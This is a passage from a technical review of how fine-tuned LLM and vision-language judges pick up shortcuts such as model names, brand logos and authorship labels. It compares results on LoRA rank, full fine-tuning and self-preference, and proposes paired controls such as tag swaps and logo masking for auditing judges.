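According to this account, when tokens are sparse, following the token already brings the training error close to its minimum. Little error is left to make the model learn anything else, and extra rank only lets it follow the token more cleanly. When tokens are dense, the model learns the token so quickly that relying on it further soon stops reducing the error. The remaining errors then train the directions added by the extra rank to use the real evidence.

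The argument is weakest in its step about sparse tokens. When half of the positive reviews have a date, a rule that uses only the date gets 75% of the training set right and leaves 0.69 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, which is far from the minimum error. Both figures are the same for one date as for twenty, because the sparse and dense conditions tag the same share of reviews.

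The formula in the thesis doesn't produce a reversal either. It compares the pull of real evidence with the pull of the token:

pull of evidence / pull of token ≈ a_u(r) / (αp × a_ψ(1))

Here p is the share of training texts that contain tokens. The ratio rises with rank whether α is large or small, so based on the ratio alone, higher rank would always favour the evidence. The opposite result for sparse tokens comes from the added assumption that evidence would barely reduce the error.

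### Rank or training time

Faster learning at higher ranks may explain the pattern better. Early in training, a model learns to use the token, and the gap opens. Later it learns to use the content of the reviews and makes fewer mistakes on the clean ones, so the gap closes. A single country name is a weak signal, so after a short run a low-rank model may have barely started to use it, while a high-rank model already relies on it. When tokens make up a tenth of the text, every model learns to use them quickly, and the high-rank models have learned more of the task.

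In the thesis's one relevant experiment, Mateos Salles trained the smallest model on densely tagged IMDB reviews for up to 60 times as long as in the main runs. The table gives the gaps, in points, at the lowest and highest ranks.

| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 | 6.97 | 13.17 |
| 5,000 | 6.95 | 4.26 | 2.69 |
| 30,000 | 5.27 | 4.34 | 0.93 |

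After 5,000 steps, the rank-1 model had the same gap as the rank-64 model after 500. The difference between the two ranks shrank from 13 points to less than one. Most of the apparent protection from high rank in this case therefore came from reaching that gap in fewer steps.

The table also supports the thesis's claim that longer training doesn't remove the problem. At 30,000 steps, dates still raised accuracy on the tagged reviews by 17 to 21 points. This gap can shrink without the model relying less on dates. The model may only have become better at reviews without them, and it might still follow a date that contradicts the text.

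Nobody has yet tested the learning-speed explanation on sparse tokens, because the longer runs all used dense ones. If the explanation is right, the gap for a rank-1 model trained on single country names should first grow and then shrink.

### Whether LoRA itself is to blame

The paper's title warns LoRA users in particular, so the comparison with full fine-tuning is important even though it appears in an appendix. If LoRA caused the problem, fully fine-tuned models, whose weights can all change, should rely on the tokens less. These are the gaps on IMDB, with the LoRA figures taken from the dense condition.

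| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-xs (22M) | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic-l (335M) | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM-3B | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

For the three small models, full fine-tuning was close to LoRA at rank 64 or somewhat better. For both 3-billion-parameter models, it was clearly worse than LoRA at any rank. LoRA can't be the root cause, because replacing it with full fine-tuning made the gap several times larger in these two models.

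The comparison is rough, because the thesis doesn't state how many tokens the fully tuned models were trained on, or for how long. The large gaps might come from a training setup that suited those two models badly and left them weak on clean reviews. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that switching to full fine-tuning would fix a model's reliance on names.

Switching to a variant of LoRA doesn't help either. Mateos Salles repeated the tests on the two Arctic models with DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. With dense tokens on IMDB, the smallest model's gap fell from 14.3 points at rank 1 to 6.2 at rank 64, much as it had with LoRA. With sparse tokens, it rose from 2.2 points at rank 1 to 6.5 at rank 16, then fell to 5.7 at rank 64. The learning-speed explanation predicts a rise followed by a fall, though one curve is weak evidence for it.

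In all these experiments, models came to depend on the token as long as it predicted the label, at every size and with all three tuning methods. A team shouldn't count on its choice of rank to keep a judge from learning a name. It should run the tag swap on the finished judge, trained at the rank and for the length the team will use.

### Attention as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose detecting the problem from the model's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes as the model processes a text. The entropy of these weights is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few tokens receive most of it. Under their rule, the training data may contain a shortcut if entropy for one class stays below 95% of entropy for the other.

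The published examples compare a positive review that contains dates with a negative review that doesn't, at two ranks and with sparse and dense tokens. They use one attention head, one of the many units that compute attention weights, in the smallest model. The dated review's entropy was between 87% and 94% of the other's, so all four comparisons met the rule.

However, the dated review is shorter, with about 190 words and punctuation marks compared with 310. The highest possible entropy for n tokens is log₂ n, which is about 7.6 bits for the short review and 8.3 for the long one. A model that spread its attention evenly, and so gave the dates no special weight, would have a ratio of about 91% and also meet the rule.

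Comparing the same review with and without its dates would remove this problem. Even then, attention only suggests which tokens the model used, whereas swapping the tag directly tests whether the model's verdict changes.

### Evidence that tuning can steady a judge

Research on actual judges gives a more favourable picture of fine-tuning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. A pair counts as inconsistent if the judge's verdict on the two answers changes with their order.

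In the harder half of the test, one model wrote all six answers to each question, so they are close in quality. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs in this half for six tuned judges and their base models.

| Tuned judge | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
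| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six judges improved by 21% to 35% of their base model's rate. JudgeLRM-3B got 10% worse. Feng and colleagues suspect that biases in its training data are the cause, and they think a small model is more likely to absorb them. This explanation fits the Brown results, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it by changing the data, and the larger JudgeLRM improved.

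Despite the improvements, most of these judges were still less consistent than one that picked a winner at random each time, which would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs. The untuned Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, was inconsistent on 38.8%, a lower rate than any of the six. A team that mainly wants steadier verdicts may gain more from a better base model than from tuning an old one.

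A judge can also be consistent while relying entirely on names. If it always chose the more famous brand, it would pick the same answer in either order and never contradict itself. It would also score perfectly on Sage's count of how many verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. The hard half of the test can't reveal such a judge, because all the answers come from one model. A tuned judge could therefore get a better Sage score even if it had learned from its labels to rely on a name.

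### Judges and newer models

A judge's accuracy can also fall when the models it evaluates change, even if it has learned nothing about names. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) split nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one, based on how often each model solved competition maths problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and fine-tuned three judge models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on pairs from one group or the other. They used three training recipes for each judge model, which gave nine comparisons.

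Every judge trained on the older group did worse on the newer group's solutions than on the older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Unfamiliarity seems to explain much of this drop, not just the difficulty of the newer solutions, because in eight of the nine comparisons, judges trained on the newer group did worse on the older solutions than on the newer ones. Training on the newer group instead of the older one raised accuracy on the newer solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered it on the older ones by at most 3.3 points.

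Updating three existing judges with newer solutions shrank the drop on newer solutions from between 1.6 and 5.5 points to between 0.4 and 2.9. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, by up to 10.2 points, so an audit that reuses training questions will overestimate a judge's accuracy.

Singh and colleagues always took both solutions in a pair from the same model, so the judges couldn't learn to prefer one model's solutions over another's. The judges were still less accurate on solutions from newer models. If a judge starts misjudging a new vendor's answers, then, it may not be because it favours the old vendor's name. A team can check by swapping the tags on the same answers and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change.

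Retraining a judge on fresh data helps it with newer models, but can also teach it to rely on model names if the new pairs compare recent models with older, weaker ones.

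## Names and brands in vision-language judges

No published experiment seems to have trained a vision-language judge with LoRA on items that carry names or brands and then tested it with paired controls. Developers do fine-tune vision-language judges, though. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes several models adapted with LoRA to mark unsupported passages in answers about images. The 8-billion-parameter judge in *Lost in Translation* (2026) was trained to give its verdict without any reasoning, and scored 14% higher than the same model with a plain prompt. For now, evidence about how names affect such judges has to come from related experiments.

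### The closest experiments

The closest study is of reward models that learned to score answers without using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used three preference datasets in which each item has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They replaced the text output of InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, with a layer that scores an answer. They also trained a text-only version on the same data without the images. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

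| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The model that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average, so the wording of the answers was nearly enough to pick the winner. The reason is clear in POVID, which created its worse answers by inserting false details into good ones, often details irrelevant to the question.

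When text alone gets 99.5% right, an image has almost nothing to add, so these figures don't prove that the first model ignored its images. Testing each model on the other two datasets gives better evidence. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and the models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of that difference would appear even in a judge that used images well, since pairs that one model gets wrong are often hard or mislabelled. Still, a gap this large suggests that the two kinds of model had learned much the same text clues. A vendor's name in the prompt would be another such clue, and would be easier to learn.

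The closest paired test of names has no images. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a small text encoder that chooses among options, each written as a name plus a description. In 951 questions, they moved every name to another option's description, then counted how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. The released model did so 52.7% of the time, and their main fine-tuned version 58.8%. Three more training runs gave 47.8%, 54.6% and 55.8%, so fine-tuning probably had little effect on how much the model relied on names. It raised the main version's accuracy on ordinary questions from 69.9% to 86.4%. The names were categories such as "billing", and the tuning was not LoRA, but the result shows that a model can become much more accurate while relying on names as much as before.

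### Three ways for a name to reach the verdict

A typical vision-language judge has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model combines them with the prompt to produce a verdict.

A name in the prompt reaches the language model as ordinary text, without passing through the encoder or the projector, so the findings on text judges apply to it directly. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three untuned commercial models chose from lists of ten products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models recommended the real one in all 670 valid trials. The preference didn't have to outweigh any difference in quality, so the result is an upper limit on the effect of a name.

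Words can also appear inside the image, such as on packaging or in a watermark. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) studies text overlays that lead models to misdescribe a video. In one example, a bowling alley has an AMF logo on its wall, but the false statement names Brunswick. An auditor who has cleaned the prompt may easily overlook text inside the image.

*Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) tested models on purely pictorial logos, such as McDonald's golden arches. The models gave the brand name and often stated that the text was visible, an error the paper attributes to the projector. Removing every written name from a photograph can therefore still leave the brand recognizable to a judge.

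According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models neglect visual detail in favour of things they can name. A famous logo may therefore influence a judge more than a crooked seam, which has no ready name, even when the seam is the evidence the judge ought to use. The paper also fine-tuned models on arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, from "Mary" to random strings. Afterwards, a simple classifier could tell the shapes apart more accurately from a Qwen model's internal signals. A new vendor's logo might become easier for a judge to use in the same way if the training prompts pair it with the vendor's name.

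*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) found that names helped Qwen3-VL-8B match shapes but didn't explain why it failed to use some of the information it had encoded. The model matched abstract squiggles correctly 41% of the time, while a classifier trained on its internal signals reached 64%. Both figures were higher for shapes that have names, but the gap between them changed by only 1.8 points.

### What LoRA trains and what a frozen encoder prevents

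Researchers usually apply LoRA to the language model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for example, applies rank-8 LoRA only to the language model's attention layers. A separate stage trains the projector while the vision encoder and language model stay frozen.

If a logo is too small or too unusual for a frozen vision encoder to register, tuning the language model won't recover it. But an encoder trained on web images already registers many logos, and the language model can learn that one of them tends to come with the verdict "A".

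Frozen encoders pass on logo associations to the systems built on them. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, supplies the vision encoder for many larger systems. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) collected about 87,000 logo images and searched for those that CLIP-type models link to unrelated concepts. They pasted each logo into the top left corner of a set of test images and counted how often the model then predicted a target concept. An Adidas logo on a photograph of a person led one model to classify the person as greedy.

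They also tested three classifiers of hateful memes, each with small trained parts on top of frozen CLIP features. As the number of pasted logos rose, the accuracy of two of the three fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. The logos were chosen for their effect from a very large collection, so the result doesn't show how a typical brand's logo would affect accuracy. But it does mean that a logo can affect a trained classifier's decision through a frozen encoder.

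Such links can also arise without anyone planting them. Qraitem and colleagues describe earlier research in which image classifiers used a Chinese watermark as a clue for the "carton" class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Such a watermark is similar to a name tag because it often shows who owns the picture.

### Coloured patches in a CLIP encoder

Mateos Salles extended his planted-token experiments to images using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. He gave each marked class its own patch, then adapted CLIP's vision encoder to the task with either LoRA or a linear probe, which trains one classification layer and leaves the encoder frozen. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between patched and clean test images when all ten classes had patches.

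| Training method | 5% of images patched | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 77.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 89.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 89.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 87.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 16.7 |

When every training image had a patch, the LoRA-tuned encoder learned almost nothing else. Its accuracy was 88 to 89 points lower on clean images than on patched ones, so it was at most about 12% on clean images, where guessing gives 10%. The gap was also close to its maximum in the runs with fewer marked classes. With one marked class out of ten, the gap can't exceed 10 points, and it was 9.9 or 10.0 at every rank. Unlike in the text experiments, rank made little difference, except that rank 1 had a smaller gap when every training image had a patch.

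The small gaps don't establish Mateos Salles's conclusion that the encoder is fairly robust as long as some images have no patch. The problem is the same as with the dates in film reviews. An encoder that already classifies most clean images correctly can gain little accuracy from a patch, even if it follows the patch every time. Finding out whether it follows the patch or the picture would require a patch that contradicts the picture, and the table contains no such test.

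Freezing the encoder helped only at 100%, where the probe's gap was 16.7 points. With five marked classes, the probe's gap reached 27.9 of a possible 50 points. At 25% to 75%, its gap with ten marked classes was slightly larger than LoRA's.

A company's product photographs may be close to the 100% case, because the logo appears on nearly every item. But the patches have the same limits as the planted dates. Each one always pointed to the right class, and none had a brand's reputation.

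### Why captions may protect CLIP but not a judge

The results were very different when Mateos Salles tuned all of CLIP, both the vision encoder and the text encoder. The gap was usually below a tenth of a point, even with patches on every image of a marked class. A checkerboard pattern laid over the images made no difference either.

He attributes this to CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing an image's vector near the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Every caption followed the template "An image of a [class name]", with no mention of the patch, so the patch shifts the image's vector but not the caption's. On this account, learning to use the patch would risk pulling images away from their captions, which the loss would penalise.

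The argument has a gap, because the loss rewards a close match between picture and caption whether the model recognised the cat or the patch. If every cat picture has a red patch, a model can lower the loss by moving red patches towards "An image of a cat". A simpler explanation may be that CLIP could already match pictures of cats to the word "cat" before tuning, so there was little error left for the patch to remove. A classifier with a newly trained output layer has to learn that match during tuning.

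One of the checks is also ambiguous. Mateos Salles varied the patch from 20% to 100% of the image's size and found no change. If the largest patch was opaque, it hid the object completely, so a model that ignored patches would have done badly on those images. A gap near zero would then mean that the model had learned to use the patch.

A generative judge lacks the main thing that protects CLIP, which is a training target that describes the picture. A judge trained to output "A" or "B" has a target that describes neither candidate, and any feature that predicts the right letter can lower its loss. If the candidate with a certain logo usually wins, relying on the logo lowers the loss. Training a judge to describe each item before its verdict would put some description back into the target, but nobody has shown that this stops it from using the logo.

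Mateos Salles also tested a generative model, Phi-3.5-vision, whose encoder comes from CLIP. He put labelled example images in the prompt rather than tuning the model, with a patch in the image and a matching token in the text, and then asked about a new image. After these examples, the model tended to do worse on a patched image than on a clean one, so it had not learned to use the patch. With clean examples, adding patches to the new images lowered accuracy by 0 to 6 points. These results are mildly reassuring for a team that puts a few branded examples in its judge's prompt, but they have little bearing on fine-tuning, which repeats the association over thousands of examples and changes the model's weights.

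### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Fine-tuning can make a vision model more accurate but also more dependent on the background. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP and similar models before and after several kinds of tuning. For each prediction, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that influenced it, and counted the evidence as valid if at least half of the heatmap's total lay on the object. The percentages below combine their published accuracy and evidence figures for one CLIP model on ImageNet.

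| Model | Right, valid evidence | Right, invalid evidence | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55.1 | 8.2 | 36.7 |
| Linear probe | 61.9 | 14.8 | 23.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 67.4 | 13.8 | 18.8 |

Right answers with valid evidence and right answers with invalid evidence both became more common after tuning. The share of right answers with invalid evidence rose by well over half, and it was highest for the linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen. Across four models and four datasets, 71.3% of right answers were based on valid evidence before tuning and 67.0% after full fine-tuning, with some exceptions in individual models. Wang and colleagues give a watermark shared by one class as an example of what a model might pick up, but they didn't plant one. Heatmaps are also indirect evidence, because they only estimate which regions mattered.

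A more direct method is to swap the image. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B tuned by reinforcement learning on medical images and questions was the most accurate of three versions, at 58.8%. When the researchers replaced each image with one from another question, this version changed 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the untuned model. A version trained on text alone did better on one set of pathology questions with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). These models answered questions and didn't judge other models' work, but a rise in a tuned judge's accuracy can likewise hide a loss of attention to the image.

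### How much judges use the image

Vision-language judges often neglect the image even before any tuning. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to choose the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it contradicts the image. Access to the image raised their accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. Similarly, EmoPrefer's audio-visual judges gained nothing measurable from video.

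A judge that neglects the image in this way can still be affected by a logo in it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) studied judges that label sentences as figurative or literal, and counted the labels that changed when a matching image was added. If the judges had ignored what the image showed, about half of the changes would have been towards the meaning it depicted. For six judges, fewer than 40% were, and only one judge exceeded 50%. The images therefore changed verdicts without making them better informed. In a tag swap, such a judge can have a high flip rate and a low or even negative net follow rate.

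How much a model uses the image also depends on the task. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote questions that are hard to answer from text alone. Six open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of the simplest questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Judging makes it easier to ignore the image, because the candidates' answers supply plenty of text to compare and a guess between two candidates is right half the time.

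When text is the main evidence, multimodal judges can learn to tell who wrote it. One reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) learned to distinguish human-written text from model-written text. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, that distinction tended to favor the wrong one.

When a judge compares written answers about a picture, a name or brand is therefore more likely to influence it through the prompt than through the image. When the candidates are themselves pictures, such as product photographs or generated advertisements, the judge has to use the images, so a logo is more likely to affect its verdict. An auditor can test this by editing the images.

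### Paired controls for images

The controls below keep the product and the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each can be scored by flip rate and net follow rate, just like a swap of written tags.

| Version | What the auditor does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Logo masked | Fills the logo's area with the surrounding background | The total effect of having the logo there |
| Neutral patch | Covers the logo with a plain block of equal size | The effect of covering that area with a mark that has no brand |
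| Another logo | Puts a different logo in the same place at the same size | The effect of which brand it is |
| Name moved | Masks the logo and writes the name in the prompt, or the reverse | Whether the name acts through the image or the text |

Masking alone can mislead because the original image has both a brand and a visible mark, while the masked image has neither. Covering the logo with a neutral patch helps separate the two effects. If a judge favours the image with the logo over the image with the patch, the brand or the logo's design is responsible, since both images have a mark in the same place. If the patch lowers the score as much as masking does, the brand probably matters. If it lowers the score much more, the judge may be treating the patch as damage. Qraitem and colleagues find logos with an automatic detector and mask them in black, which counts here as a neutral patch.

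The image version of the tag swap exchanges the two candidates' logos and uses an invented logo as the placebo. The invented logo should look nothing like a real one, because a judge could respond to a near-copy based on the original brand's reputation. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests models on Adidas logos with a fourth stripe and Mercedes stars with a fourth point, on the hypothesis that the models will mistake them for the genuine logos.

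*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tests the effect of words inside an image. It pastes either a misleading word or the object's true name onto the same photograph, and measures how many more naming errors the misleading word causes. Both versions contain a word, so the difference comes from what the word means. A brand audit can use the same design with two brand names in the same typeface.

To find out whether a vendor's name affects the judge through the image or the prompt, the auditor needs four versions of each pair, with the name in the image only, in the prompt only, in both and in neither. Suppose the vendor's product wins 50% of comparisons with no name, 56% with only the logo, 65% with only the written name and 66% with both. The written name has the larger effect, and the logo adds just one point to it. But the logo adds six points on its own, so if a team deleted only the written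 name, the vendor would keep six of its 16 extra points. A further version, with one brand's logo in the image and another's name in the prompt, shows which one the judge favors when they conflict. *Words or Vision* (2025) sets up a similar conflict by having models identify a webpage's brand from a screenshot accompanied by matching, corrupted or irrelevant text.

Editing an image can introduce new clues, so the auditor should save every version, including the unedited one, with the same software, size and compression. The auditor should also run the test at the resolution the judge will use in production. Asking the model to name the brand in each image also helps, because if it can't, a net follow rate of zero may only mean that the logo was too small to read.

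The layout of the images needs to stay fixed too. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether an agent had completed a task in a simple grid world. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successful runs when the frames formed one storyboard and 78% when they were separate images. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about 18 runs, but a 50-point difference is large enough to take seriously. A brand audit that shows two products side by side in one image may not predict how the judge behaves when it receives them as separate images.

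The same experiment shows why the audit also needs pairs in which the quality changes. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both layouts, but it rejected 94% of the successful runs. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of them but never accepted a success while rejecting its matched failure. Either judge could pass a logo test simply by being insensitive to everything. *Scale-Aware Reference Attention for Mannequin-to-Model Gown Generation* (2026), a study of generated fashion photographs, offers one remedy. It removes all method, model and gown names from the images its judges compare, and uses a judge only if the judge gets at least 18 of 20 control cases right in each category, such as telling a real photograph from a blurred copy.

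Finally, a judge can depend on a clue without choosing whatever the clue points to. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used LoRA to tune two text judges to find the step at which an agent's run went wrong, and both reached nearly 100% accuracy. When the run was allowed to continue past its usual end, the faulty step stayed the same, but the tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points on this test. None of the answers moved to the step that the altered clue indicated, so the follow rate was zero. Similarly, in a brand audit, swapping logos might move few verdicts towards either brand even though masking them makes the judge much less accurate. The auditor should therefore measure both the net follow rate and the change in accuracy when logos are masked, using pairs where people have agreed on the better item.

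## Telling a name shortcut from style recognition and from fair use of a name

A judge that nearly always picks one vendor's answers may be relying on the vendor's name, recognising its style, or correctly judging its answers to be better. No single paired control can distinguish these explanations, but running several on the same pairs usually rules some of them out. The judge's written reasons are little help, because judges rarely mention a tag even when it changed their verdict.

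### Reading the controls together

In the table, "many" means that clearly more verdicts change than when the auditor swaps two placebo names. This definition does not apply where the placebo names themselves are the evidence.

| Swapping the tags | Removing the tags | Further evidence | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves many verdicts towards the name | Changes few | None needed | The judge follows the name, but the text usually points the same way |
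| Moves many verdicts towards the name | Changes many | A neutral tag has the same effect as removal | The name decides many pairs that the text alone would decide differently |
| Changes few | Changes few | The source prior still predicts the verdicts | The judge recognises style, or the favoured source really is better |
| Changes many | Either | Placebo names change as many | The judge is unstable or reacts to any change of name |
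| Changes many, in both directions | Lowers accuracy | Placebo names change few | The judge depends on the names without favouring one |

A judge can rely on names and still change few verdicts when they are removed. Suppose the favoured vendor wrote the better answer in 190 of 200 pairs. With the names visible, the judge picks that vendor every time. With the names removed, only ten verdicts change even if the judge compares the answers perfectly. Swapping the names between the answers could change all 200. An auditor who tested only removal would miss the shortcut, which would start to matter as soon as the rival's answers improved.

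If removing the names also changes many verdicts, the neutral tag shows whether the judge is reacting to the missing names or only to the missing line. None of these patterns shows that fine-tuning caused the problem unless the untuned judge reacts less to the same pairs.

A judge could still have a small bias when the net follow rate is near zero. If 12 of 200 verdicts flip, six in each direction, the rate is zero, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. To check that the test can detect a bias, the auditor can tell the judge in the prompt to prefer the vendor and repeat the swap. If the rate stays at zero, the judge may be unable to read the name, or the script may not be swapping it.

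### What a label does when it names nobody

A label can change a judge's scores even if it carries no reputation. Chae and colleagues showed this with selections of story ingredients. The selections contained none of the models' own prose, but each model had recognisable habits. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the other 299 identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

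These habits barely affected the eight judges that spread out their scores. Without labels, their average self-preference was close to zero. So a source that a classifier can recognise doesn't necessarily influence a judge, although one selection may have given a judge too little information.

The average effect across the ten judges was an estimated 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44 after allowing for differences between judges. The effect typically varied by 0.41 points from judge to judge, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

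For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues gave each judge 40 pairs, each with one of its own selections and one by another model. The judge had scored the two almost equally without labels, within 0.25 points overall and within one point on each of four criteria. It now scored every selection separately, three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The ten judges made 4,800 runs in total, with these average scores out of 7:

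| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points and the true source by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each pair was matched to start with nearly equal scores, which largely guarantees that the true source has little effect, so this result can't show that judges never favour their own work. The label's equal effect on both kinds of selection is more informative, because it means false labels changed scores as much as true ones.

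Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. About two-thirds of the gap between the labels therefore came from marking down work labelled as another model's. Six judges raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only clear change was a rise under "your own", and for GPT-5.5 it was a drop under "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels than with no label. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model", by 0.19 to 0.65 points.

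These judges were untuned and the labels named no model, so neither a win rate nor a brand's reputation could have caused the shift. A team that tunes a Qwen model to compare Qwen with a rival might see a similar effect in its tag swap, even if the judge learned nothing about either name from the training labels. Popov found no general preference for a judge's own family name, so the effect may not appear.

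Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. If a judge scores several criteria, the auditor should check the effect of the swap on each one, because opposite shifts can partly cancel in the total.

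### Recognised style or better work

If one source keeps winning and neither swapping nor removing the tags changes much, the auditor still has to find out whether the judge recognises that source's style or correctly prefers its work. The same problem arises in research on self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference and self-recognition separately, because a model can favour its own text without being able to identify it.

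In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was wrong in few of these pairs. A vendor's good record can similarly hide a judge's bias, which shows only in pairs the vendor should lose.

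Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to see that its own solution is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The better answer stayed in place as the opponent. The preference specific to the judge's own answer is then

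excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some judges still showed substantial self-preference beyond the control. On open-ended instructions, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 43.5%, and subtracting the control left 22.9 percentage points.

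The control matches answers on whether they are inferior, but not on how convincing they are. Two wrong answers can also contain different mistakes, and a judge may prefer the one with the mistake the judge itself makes, whoever wrote it. So the remaining excess is not purely a reaction to authorship.

An auditor can use the same substitution to test for a vendor preference. Suppose people preferred the rival's answer in a set of pairs, but the tuned judge picked the favoured vendor's answer in 40% of them. The auditor replaces the vendor's answers with other vendors' answers that people also rated below the rival's. If the judge picks those 34% of the time, 34 of the 40 percentage points are ordinary misjudgement and only six are specific to the favoured vendor.

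Changing an answer's wording while keeping its meaning tests style more directly. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing just two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong. But a clumsy synonym can also make an answer read worse, so an auditor should make the same kind of change to the rival's answers and check whether it hurts the favoured vendor more.

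Another check is residual accuracy, which *Auditing Failure Attribution* defines as a judge's accuracy on the items that a simple predictor gets wrong. In one of its tests, GPT-4.1 and a word-frequency classifier that saw only one turn at a time each found the faulty turn in 82 of 163 failed agent runs. But GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed.

GPT-4.1 clearly had a skill that the classifier lacked. EmoPrefer's tuned text judge showed little sign of such a skill, since it was usually wrong on the conflict pairs, where the source prior gives the wrong answer. If a judge does well on these pairs, that suggests the favoured source wins largely on merit.

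### Depending on a cue without following it

A judge follows a cue if its answer changes to match the cue. It depends on a cue if changing the cue makes its answers worse, even if the new answers don't match the cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, the cue is the place where an agent's written reasoning stops, not a name.

The test used 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with 30 steps and one planted error. Planting the error left the later steps without reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 runs. The researchers tuned two Qwen models on these runs with LoRA at rank 16, training each model twice and always testing it on unseen tasks. They then filled in the missing reasoning with either one generic sentence or new reasoning about the task. This left the error in place but made step 30 the last step with reasoning.

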